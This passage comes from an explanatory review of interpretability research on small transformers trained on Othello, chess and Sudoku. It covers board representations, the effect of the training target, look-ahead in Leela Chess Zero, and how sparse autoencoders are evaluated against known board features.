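Another reply is that a tidier method may not be possible with eight layers, which are too few to update a complete board after every move using a single module that calculates the flips. The commenter who argues this also doubts that general rules would save much, because the network would still have to apply them separately at every square. On this view, heuristics that are probably right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best the design allows.

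That would explain the heuristics without implying that they form an algorithm. If it is correct, the heuristics should be less common in a network without the depth problem. One commenter proposes giving a transformer the current board as an image, so that it only has to find the legal moves. Another expects such a network to learn an exact algorithm.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the transformer in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, does more than simple pattern matching, and found evidence that it looks ahead. It represents future optimal moves, and in some positions its output depends on them. But Leela has one token for each square of the board and has to choose good moves, so we can infer little from the result about what a transformer learns from a list of moves when it is trained only to predict legal ones.

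### What would separate the views

Much of the dispute depends on how short a complete description of the network's rules could be. Lin and colleagues planned to find the rules automatically and rebuild Othello-GPT by hand, which would test whether the rules are sufficient. To test whether the rules are independent, a researcher could build one version that gives every neuron its own fitted rule, as Singh and colleagues did for some neurons, and another that generates all the rules by shifting and rotating a few templates across the board.

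If the template version kept the error rate near 0.01%, it would be misleading to call the network a bag of independent heuristics. If only the individually fitted version kept it that low, Lin and colleagues' description of the network as a bag of heuristics would be right in the sense that matters. Neither version can be built yet, because nobody has a set of flip rules that works even approximately across the first five layers.

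Symmetry allows an easier test. Rotating the Othello board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it across either long diagonal, leaves the starting position unchanged, so every random game has three equally likely counterparts. A network with one general set of rules should tend to make the same mistakes in all four games, while separately learned heuristics would more often fail in one and succeed in the others. At an error rate of 0.01% per move, the 3.8 million validation games should contain over 20,000 mistakes. Finding different mistakes across the four games wouldn't prove that the network uses separate heuristics, since training can also add small random errors to a general method.

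Researchers are still far from a complete account of Othello-GPT. The 610 closely matched pattern neurons make up less than 4% of the network's 16,384 neurons. Simple decision trees fit fewer than half of the neurons in the sixth layer well, and Singh and colleagues left out the last layer because simple rules explained it poorly.

Maar also found a result that none of the existing circuits explain. He removed the direct contributions of the second to seventh layers from the last MLP's input, leaving only the outputs of the first layer and the last attention layer. The network's top choice was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% in the intact network. Almost everything needed to choose a legal move must therefore pass through the last attention layer, including whatever the pattern neurons contribute. Maar didn't trace how it does so.

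## What changes with the training target, the rules and the model's size

Comparing networks can help show how much of the structure in Othello-GPT comes from the legal-move objective, though the networks compared usually differ in more than one way.

### Smaller and deeper networks

Othello-GPT's bag of heuristics may be a product of its size more than of its training objective. Its 25 million parameters may be far too many for a game with such short rules. A network with spare capacity could store hundreds of local rules because nothing forces it to learn a more compact method.

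Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer on over 20 million random games. On 500 other games, the smallest model, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move 94.9% of the time. Most of the larger models did so over 99% of the time. This measure is lenient because it counts only each model's top choice.

In the eight-layer, eight-head model, linear mine/yours probes were 90.8% accurate after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth. Accuracy after the first layer was about the same in models with one, four and eight layers. Garg's baseline, which tracks who played where but never flips a disc, was 81% accurate. If it would do as well on these games, accuracy after one layer is about halfway between that baseline and 100%.

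Hazineh and colleagues then tested whether the models use these boards. After a move, they edited the activations so that the probe read the board that a different move from the same position would have produced. The four-layer, one-head model's predictions moved towards those for the other board, much as the eight-layer model's did, but the one-layer model's predictions did not. They conclude that shallow networks represent the board without using it.

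That conclusion doesn't follow for the one-layer model. The edit changed the output of its only layer, and the only step after that is the final conversion to move scores. Edits after the last two layers of the eight-layer model failed too, although that model does use its board. A fairer test would edit the one-layer model between its attention heads and its MLP.

The four-layer result is more informative. That model has about half of Othello-GPT's parameters (the number of heads doesn't affect the count, because heads divide up the same width), so a much smaller network can still use a represented board. This doesn't settle the worry about heuristics, since Hazineh and colleagues didn't trace how the small models compute flips. But He and colleagues found a local check for flips in a model with only 1.2 million parameters, which suggests that such rules don't depend on a large surplus of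 capacity. Even a one-layer model of Othello-GPT's width has 2,048 neurons, over twice the number of board patterns that can make a move legal, but it has too little depth, because it must work out the colours and the legal moves in the same layer.

A deeper network doesn't necessarily compute the board in an earlier layer. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer model on the same 16 million human chess games. The 8-layer model represented the board most accurately after layer 6, with 99.1% of squares correct. The 16-layer model didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12, though it eventually got 99.6% correct. The training loss doesn't reward computing the board early, so the layer where it appears may depend as much on the number of layers as on how hard the board is to compute.

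### Changing the rules but not the objective

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) kept the network and the objective fixed and changed the game. Their models have the same depth and width as Othello-GPT. They trained each single-game model on 20 million random games, and also trained models on mixtures of two games, with 20 million of each.

| Game | Difference from ordinary Othello | α score, trained alone | α score, mixed with ordinary Othello |
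|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | none | 0.995 | 0.991 to 0.992 |
| NoMidFlip | a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| DelFlank | discs start spread out, a move is legal next to one's own disc, and trapped discs disappear | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Iago | the tokens for the squares are shuffled | 0.994 | 0.991 |

The α score compares models across games that offer different numbers of legal moves. If *P* is the correct distribution over next moves, *Q* the model's prediction and *U* an equal probability for every move in the vocabulary, then

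$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel U)}.$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q)$ is the extra loss from predicting *Q* when the truth is *P*. A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores 0, and confident mistakes can push the score below 0. When 10 of the 65 possible moves (including the pass) are legal, the denominator is ln 6.5, or 1.87 nats. A model that puts 1% of its probability on illegal moves and spreads the rest evenly over the legal ones has a divergence of 0.010 nats and scores 0.995, matching the Classic model's average. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

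Linear probes could read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every variant, so the presence of a board representation doesn't depend on the exact flipping rule. But legality depends on who owns which disc in every variant, so these games can't show whether a network would still represent ownership if it didn't help predict legal moves. A version in which discs flip as usual but any empty square next to a disc is legal could test this. If a network trained on that game still represented the discs' colours, training on legal moves would be producing structure that isn't needed to predict them. This would be the Othello counterpart of training AlphaToe without its game-over token.

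### The same board under different names

Iago is the same game as Classic but with different notation, so in the model trained on both, the same token can stand for two different squares, depending on the game. The probe directions for the two games at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, no higher than chance.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation *R* that brings one set of directions as close as possible to the other:

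$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\ \lVert W_{\text{Iago}}-W_{\text{Classic}}R\rVert.$$

After this alignment the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The random baseline is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even random directions fairly close together. But a rotation can't change the angles between directions within a set, so a similarity of 0.98 means that the directions for the 64 squares are arranged in nearly the same way in both games.

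The rotation also works on the network's activations. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers, then ran the model on Classic games. When they applied the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its α score on those moves was −2.9. The later layers therefore seem to run much the same computation for both games, in rotated coordinates. This is good evidence that the learned structure reflects the game more than the particular tokens.

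The probe directions for games with different rules were similar even before alignment. The raw similarity between Classic and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between Classic and DelFlank it was about 0.67, and alignment raised it above 0.90 in most layers. When Chawla and colleagues used one game's probe directions to edit the represented board of the other, the predicted moves changed nearly as reliably as with that other game's own directions.

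For DelFlank, this success is weaker evidence of a shared board than it seems. If two directions of equal length have a similarity of 0.67, adding one changes the other's probe score 67% as much as adding the other itself would. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers and note that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary. A strong edit could therefore succeed even when the directions match only partly.

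### One network with two sets of rules

Many lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. After such a list *s*, the best prediction mixes the legal moves of the two games:

$$P(x\mid s)=P(g_1\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V_1]}{|V_1|}+P(g_2\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V_2]}{|V_2|},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sets of legal moves in games $g_1$ and $g_2$. The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A random player is more likely to make a particular move when there are fewer alternatives, so if Classic offered 8 legal moves at some turn and NoMidFlip offered 10, a move that both allow multiplies the odds of Classic by 10/8.

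The loss still depends only on the next move, but to minimise it, a network has to work out the legal moves on two boards and estimate which game the moves come from. The mixed model does much of this. From the fifth layer on, probes could recover the probability of each game with about 90% fidelity, while probes on the first four layers did no better than a baseline that used only the moves and their positions in the sequence. NoMidFlip probes could also recover squares on which the two boards disagree, though their accuracy fell as the game went on.

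Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a circuit of three components. The MLP in layer 4 marks the squares on which the two boards disagree, one attention head in layer 5 passes this information on, and the MLP in layer 5 processes it further. They tested the circuit on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Normally, 48% of the probability on these moves went to Classic moves. Pushing the circuit towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

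Removing the circuit raised the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. It also lowered the total probability of valid moves from 0.999 to 0.964, so most of the lost probability went to moves that neither game allows. The circuit's components probably do more than choose between games.

DelFlank gave a different result. Its rules are so permissive that a random DelFlank game rarely stays legal under Classic rules for long. Out of 20 million games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in both after 5 moves and only 19 after 10. On move sequences that are legal in both, probes after layer 5 were about 99% accurate on the Classic board but only 67% accurate on the DelFlank board. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77.4%, while the same push at layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted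 moves.

The network thus kept a second board in the mixture where it often helped and mostly dropped it in the one where it almost never did. We would expect this if training produces a representation only when it lowers the loss enough. The result also shows how much the data matter, since the loss function and the network were the same for both mixtures.

### What human games add

Karvonen suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT represented the board less accurately because it was trained on too few games, and turned to chess, where human games are plentiful. The chess models read games one character at a time in standard notation and chose legal moves at least 99.6% of the time.

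These models represent the board accurately, so training on human games probably doesn't by itself prevent a network from doing so, though a chess board is easier to track than an Othello board. To check that the models use this representation, Karvonen edited it in 5,000 positions to remove a piece the model was about to move. The edit raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

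The models also represented player skill, which random games don't contain. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating their skill helps predict the next move. Karvonen trained linear probes to tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% of the time on a network with random parameters.

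To change how well the model plays, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations. A second version instead added a vector taken from the skill probe. The table gives the 16-layer model's win rate over 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine.

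| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after a random opening the model predicts the moves of weak players, because strong players wouldn't have reached such a position. Adding the skill direction corrects the model's estimate of the players' skill. The explanation is plausible, and it shows how the training target can hide a model's ability. The model is trained to continue the game as its players would, so a bad move can be the correct prediction.

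Estimating skill would not help a chess model predict random legal moves, but a probe might still decode skill from it. Baldwin could decode a preference for one corner even from an Othello network trained without that preference. Running the skill probe on a legal-move chess model would show how much of the 90.5% comes from training on human moves and how much from the positions alone.

Maia-3, another chess transformer that predicts human moves, shows that structure of this kind is easy to misread. It receives the board directly and imitates players of a chosen strength. In its 5-million-parameter version, one attention head seems to evaluate knight moves in general, although it looks like a detector for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. Removing that head lowers the score of forks against the king and queen by 2.78 on average, while removing any other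 head in the same layer changes it by at most 0.14. But removing it also raises the score of pointless knight moves by 0.78 and hardly changes the score of pawn forks. Training to predict human moves rewards such evaluation, unlike training only on legal moves, because people tend to avoid pointless moves.

### Look-ahead in a network trained on search

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero has a more demanding target. A search program explores many continuations of a position, and the network learns to predict which moves the search favours. Taking account of what will happen after each move helps the network do this in a single run, without searching.

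Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle has one best line of play, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The researchers ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first.

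The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

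One attention head carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one of its attention weights to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This is strong evidence for a specific pathway, though it implies that the weight mattered less in most puzzles.

The choice of puzzles makes the effect look more general than it is. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the researchers filtered the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the important head matters most when the opponent replies on the first move's square. Cruz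 also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the sequence, which are the player's third and fourth. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others, and probes could detect the seventh move only slightly. Leela seems to have learned look-ahead for particular kinds of position rather than a general search procedure.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can also reach a solution and then lose it. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations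 near the end of the network to make Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. But the edit probably does more than stop this override. With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. The solution to a puzzle is often a bold move, so making Leela favor bold moves should help even when it hasn't found the solution.

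They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the 8,648 puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The target would therefore have favored the correct move, but such positions are probably too rare in training for the network to have learned to treat them as exceptions. A target determines the ideal output, but a network trained mostly on common positions may still have mechanisms that conflict on rare ones.

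Leela's look-ahead could come from its training target, but it could also come from its 109 million parameters, its attention in every direction, or the fact that it receives the board instead of having to reconstruct it. A clean comparison would train the same design on the same positions, with a target that gives every legal move equal probability. If the third move then had no special effect, the search-based target would be responsible for the look-ahead.

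A test of whether Othello-GPT represents future moves would have to rule out predictions based on the current board alone. In a random game nobody can predict which legal move comes next, but the board limits what can follow, so a probe could beat chance at predicting the move two turns ahead just by reading the board. To show look-ahead, the probe would have to beat a predictor that knows the true board, and editing what the probe reads would have to change the model's next prediction. The same problem arises when testing whether the model computes who is ahead. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello training helps a network learn which colour has more discs, but a network can work that out from an ordinary board without having already computed it.

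### Rows, columns and boxes in a Sudoku model

In Sudoku, the player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a solving program took on 2.7 million puzzles. Each token names a cell and a digit, and special tokens mark where the program guesses and where it abandons a failed guess. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles.

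This target requires the model to learn much more than legality. A digit is legal in an empty cell if it doesn't already appear in that cell's row, column or box. The solver first fills the cells where only one digit is possible. It then looks for digits that have only one possible place in a row, column or box, and guesses only when both methods fail. At most steps, the model has to rule out many legal entries that the solver wouldn't make yet.

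Kniazev and Fijalkow probed a Sudoku model's activations just after the starting digits. Probes for which digit fills each cell reached about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit appears in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. They conclude that the model organises the grid by the rows, columns and boxes that the rules refer to, instead of by cells.

The 80% accuracy supports this. The digit in a filled cell always appears in the cell's row, column and box, so a probe that could read only which digits are in those groups could pick one that appears in all three. It would go wrong only when another digit also appeared in all three. A rough calculation puts such a probe's accuracy at about 80% for a puzzle with 25 filled cells scattered at random, so the cell probes may not have read anything about individual cells.

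The rules may not be the only reason the model represents rows, columns and boxes rather than individual cells. There are 729 combinations of cell and digit, but the model's residual stream has only 576 dimensions, so it can't give each combination an independent direction. Rows, columns and boxes need only 243 directions. A wider model might represent the cells as well, but Kniazev and Fijalkow tested only one size. The model can also look up a cell's contents from the starting digits, so it may not have to represent them separately.

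Reading these groups is also easier than reading Othello's colours. To find out whether a 5 appears in the top row, the model only has to check whether any of nine possible tokens is among the starting digits. A linear function of the input can do that, so at this point in the puzzle the representation doesn't meet the "learned" condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a world model. The task is harder later, because the model has to disregard digits from failed guesses.

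To test whether the model uses the groups, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited it so that the digit it was about to place seemed to be already in that cell's row, column and box. Edits in the middle layers changed the model's top choice in over 99% of cases, and the new choice was still a valid entry on the original grid in roughly 60% to 76% of cases. But edits in the earliest layers, before the probes work well, also changed the top choice in at least 95% of cases, so a changed answer isn't very specific evidence that the model uses the groups.

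The evidence about the last layer is stronger. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons there that become active when a specific cell has only one possible digit, and every cell has at least one such neuron. Before these neurons act, the model already ranks the right digit first for that cell 98.77% of the time. The neurons then raise the scores of all nine digits for that cell together, which makes the model choose the cell without changing which digit it prefers. In grids with two such cells, removing the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct entry by 0.59 on average and slightly raised the score for the other cell.

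These neurons are much easier to interpret than most in Othello-GPT, where removing all the neurons linked to one pattern usually changed a legal move's probability only slightly. The solver's strict order may be part of the reason, because it gives the model one clear condition to detect for each cell, while an Othello move can become legal along any of several lines.

### Changing the target on the same games

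These comparisons between games leave some doubt about the effect of the training target, because the data and usually the network change with it. Balogh and Jelasity come closer to isolating that effect in chess, because they trained the same network design on the same games with different targets.

Changing the training target from the recorded move to all legal moves made the model trained on 16 million human games much easier for a searching opponent to defeat, but made little difference for the model trained on 10 million random games. This fits the idea that the ideal prediction matters more than the form of the loss. Recorded moves in random games already teach a model to spread its probability over the legal moves, so the new target barely changes the ideal prediction. In human games, it shifts the ideal prediction from a few likely moves to many. However, the random-game models failed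 almost every time with either target, which could hide a real difference, and game length may also play a part.

Their results from models with an added board-prediction task also suggest that a training objective can make a network represent the board in its activations without the expected improvement in its moves.

Earlier researchers trained a Sudoku model with a special loss based on which next tokens are valid. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained a similar model with ordinary next-token prediction and report comparable accuracy. Models with the same accuracy can still use different mechanisms, so one would have to repeat the probes and the neuron analysis on models trained with each loss to learn whether the way they represent rows, columns and boxes depends on it.

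| Training target | What a good prediction needs | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in random Othello games | the owners of discs along each line | a mine/yours board that later layers use |
| Legal moves from two mixed Othello games | the legal moves on both boards and the odds of each game | largely shared board directions and a circuit that chooses between the games |
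| Free squares and the end of the game in tic-tac-toe | the owners of squares, but only to detect wins | an attention head that separates the players |
| Human chess moves | the legal moves and the players' habits | a board and an estimate of skill, both of which affect play |
| Human chess moves at a chosen strength | which legal moves such players prefer | a head that favours useful knight moves over pointless ones |
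| Chess moves favoured by a search | the consequences of each move | future moves that affect the choice in some kinds of position |
| The next step of a Sudoku solver | which digits remain possible in each cell | the digits in each row, column and box, and neurons for cells with one possible digit |

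## What the game models show about interpreting larger models

Researchers study how Othello-GPT finds legal moves mainly because they hope to learn about the much larger networks that write text and code. They could learn how transformers tend to compute things, or which research methods to trust. Game models are better suited to testing methods, because a researcher can check the answer.

### The case for Othello-GPT as a proxy

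In a 2023 follow-up to his post on the linear board, Nanda made the case for using small models to study language models. A researcher can start with a specific question about language models and build a small model that stands in well for them on that question, or pick a small model that resembles language models in general and learn as much as possible from it. Nanda recommends Othello-GPT for the second approach, and calls this a bet.

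The main similarity between Othello-GPT and larger models is that both are transformers that learned to predict the next token. Othello-GPT's task is also fairly hard, because it has too few layers to replay the game move by move. Nanda expects its way around this limit to show which kinds of algorithm are natural for transformers.

He also lists important differences. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, the syntax is rigid, and every move is either legal or illegal. The current board captures everything that matters about the earlier moves, while a page of English has no such compact summary. He doesn't expect to find Othello-GPT's specific circuits in a model like GPT-3. He had also studied small networks that learn modular arithmetic, and came to think that work, though fun, had little relevance to language models.

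Nanda wants to use Othello-GPT to practise reverse-engineering. The board probe splits the network into a part that computes the board and a part that uses it, so a researcher can study each without understanding the other. His case has little to do with world models, since he thinks the original Othello paper showed that next-token training can produce one, and that researchers should look for them in language models directly.

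Nanda says Othello-GPT is a poor place to study scaling, but he worries less about scaling than about never getting really good at interpreting even a four-layer model. He thinks that if researchers had a slow, laborious method that worked on small models, they could probably automate it, but they need the method first.

He also treats positive and negative results differently. If Othello-GPT contains some strange mechanism, transformers can learn it, and language models are somewhat more likely to have it too. If researchers don't find the mechanism, they may not have looked hard enough.

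Even positive results from game models may not carry over to larger models. Nanda warns that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can encourage backup circuits because the network has to work with parts missing. Othello-GPT's many overlapping ways of finding the same move might therefore result partly from Li and colleagues' use of dropout. Training an otherwise identical model without dropout would test this.

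### What an answer key is good for

Two of Nanda's own mistakes show why it helps to know the right answer. In one, he found neurons in the fifth layer that each seemed to compute whether a particular square was empty, but were in fact raising the scores of moves. He noticed that it made little sense for the fifth layer to compute this, because a network can work out which squares are empty in its first attention layer. Only an empty square can be legal, so the probe's direction for "empty" overlapped with the output direction for playing there.

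The other case was a neuron in the sixth layer that seemed to detect one diagonal pattern, an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then the current player's. The positions that activated the neuron most always contained the two discs. Nanda then sorted a large number of positions by whether they contained the pattern. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many other positions with it produced negative activations. Looking only at the top examples had made the neuron's behavior seem simpler than it was.

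To check whether a neuron in an Othello model responds to a particular feature of the board, researchers can label every position with a few lines of code. To check whether a neuron in a language model responds to sarcasm, someone would have to decide which of thousands of sentences are sarcastic.

### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

A researcher who trains a probe has to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, are meant to avoid this. The autoencoder takes a vector of activations *x* and rewrites it as

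$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which it is active. The dictionary has many more features than *x* has dimensions, but only a few should be active at once. A standard version learns by minimising

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. The hope is that the features will correspond to things the network represents.

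Zhang (2026) recounts in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* that earlier researchers found features for code bugs and the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 models. Researchers can recognise such features once they find them, but there is no list of everything a language model represents, so they can't count what an autoencoder missed.

Such a list exists for a board game, at least for the squares. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and over 500 on a chess model, all on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They scored each autoencoder in two ways.

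Coverage measures whether single features match single facts about the board. For each fact, such as "White has a disc on D3", they found the feature whose activity best predicted it, measured by the F1 score. Averaging these best scores over the set *G* of facts gives

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,t}F_1(i,t;g),$$

where *t* is the activation level above which feature *i* counts as on.

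Board reconstruction measures whether the board can be recovered from the features together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues recorded which facts about the board were true at least 95% of the time when each feature was active. In another 1,000 games, they combined the facts recorded for all the active features and compared the resulting board with the true one.

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
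|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders do far worse on untrained networks, so they clearly recover some structure that the networks learned in training. They also miss some of the information that probes can extract.

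The gap between reconstruction and coverage can arise because reconstruction combines features, while coverage scores only the best single feature for each disc. Suppose a disc is on D3 in 1,000 positions, and ten features each detect it in a different 100 of them, with no false alarms. Each feature has an F1 score of only 200/1,100, or 0.18, because it misses the other 900 positions. The dictionary would therefore score 0.18 for coverage of that disc, but 1 for reconstruction, because the ten features together find the disc every time.

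The activity penalty can produce features like these. Suppose the network represents two facts with perpendicular directions of length 1, and both facts are true. Using a separate feature for each takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity. A single feature for the combination points halfway between the two directions and takes only √2, or about 1.41. If the two facts often occur together, an autoencoder with spare features in its dictionary can lower its total activity by learning the combination, even though the network represents the facts separately.

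The Othello coverage scores may also be too low because of an error in the scoring code. The scoring ignores empty squares, which leaves 128 facts, two for each square. But according to Cao and colleagues, who reused the code, the code still divides by 192, so no dictionary can score above 0.667. If this applies to the published 0.52, the corrected score is about 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above 0.667, so it must come from a different calculation. The gap between autoencoders and probes is probably smaller than the table shows.

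### Finding some of the features and finding all of them

Earlier results seem to conflict on how well these methods work. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 research report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello model. Also in 2024, He and colleagues wrote that in their smaller model, dictionary learning had found "all" the types of features known from probing.

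Both can be true, because finding a feature for "your disc is on F1" shows that the method can find that type of feature, even if it misses the other 63 squares. The low count is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from one model and one way of choosing the autoencoder's settings, and includes only single features that match single squares. As with D3, a dictionary could have few such features and still represent most of the board.

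*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders give better insight into Othello-GPT than linear probes, which mainly find whatever is useful for the classification they are trained on. The autoencoder features reflected fixed properties, such as the board's edges, in early layers and changes to the discs in deeper layers. Zhang notes that the same study found features for whether a disc is stable. Karvonen and colleagues' scoring method could not have counted these features, because stability wasn't on their list of facts. They acknowledge that their scores depend on what researchers thought to include.

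Probes are therefore better for testing a specific hypothesis, while autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to look for. For example, the interpretable features that Karvonen and colleagues found usually follow the mine/yours coding that Li and colleagues had missed, although by then this only confirmed what was already known.

### What happens without the key

Researchers mostly judge autoencoders trained on language models by measures that need no labels, such as the average number of active features. Another is "loss recovered", which measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

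Karvonen and colleagues found dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features about equally good on measures that don't use labels, but the larger dictionaries had better board scores. The two kinds of measure broadly agreed, since the best dictionaries for the board were also among those that balanced sparsity against accuracy well. Measures without labels can therefore rule out bad dictionaries, but they may not identify the best of the good ones.

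Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder, with settings chosen so that each had roughly 180 to 260 features active on average. Despite this similar sparsity, their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The kind of autoencoder may not explain the whole difference, because five of the eight came from Karvonen and colleagues and used differently scaled activations. Still, anyone who looked only at sparsity could not have told an autoencoder that captured nearly the whole board from one that missed much of it.

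*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on Maia-2, a chess transformer that imitates players of different strengths. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's dictionary captures anything about chess, so the researchers tracked how well its best features matched 93 labelled concepts, such as checks, open files and the locations of pieces. They stopped training when the match no longer improved, and kept the version that matched best. This is sensible, but it means that human concepts helped to select a dictionary that was supposed to be found without them. To do the same with a language model, someone would first have to write a list of concepts.

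Some checks on an autoencoder's features don't require knowing in advance what the model represents. A researcher can train the same kind of autoencoder on a network with random parameters and compare the results, or edit a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. These checks can expose meaningless features, but they can't show how many features the autoencoder missed.

### A nearly perfect replacement that is still hard to read

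When an autoencoder fails on a language model, the cause is usually unclear. A missing feature might be due to too little training, a poor design or a model that doesn't represent things sparsely. Zhang points out that training a sparse copy of a large model to predict as well as the original is almost impossible because of the compute required. Zhang therefore chose a task small enough to rule out too little training as the cause.

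The model plays on a 6×6 board. It has six layers and a residual stream 128 numbers wide, and is about a twentieth the size of Othello-GPT. It trained on about 5.7 million random games. If a position has *k* legal moves, the model's top *k* predictions are legal 99.62% of the time on average. Linear probes that classify pieces as mine or yours recover the board with up to 98.0% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for probes that classify them as black or white, so the model seems to have learned the same kind of representation as Othello-GPT.

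Zhang trained autoencoders on the residual stream after each layer, and also trained transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that takes the input of an MLP and tries to produce its output, so it replaces the MLP's computation instead of describing the result. Feature *i* turns on only when its input $z_i$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

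Each replacement was trained to keep the model's predictions good while using few features. With any one of them in place, the top *k* predictions were still legal at least 99.29% of the time.

To find out what the features mean, Zhang fitted a decision tree to each one. Each tree made its prediction by checking up to ten yes/no facts in sequence, drawn from a set of about 700 about the position and recent moves. The table shows the share of tested features whose trees scored above each of two F1 thresholds.

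| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Features in the first layer are often very simple. For example, one is active until somebody plays on either of two particular squares. Zhang concludes that deeper layers are steadily harder to interpret, as complex, distributed representations replace local facts.

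That conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.99 the decline is steep, but at 0.90 the last layer's transcoder features do better than those in the three layers before it. Zhang adds that the trees for these last-layer features are mostly too deep and complex for a person to understand. This is a fair point, but it is about whether the rule is short rather than whether one fits.

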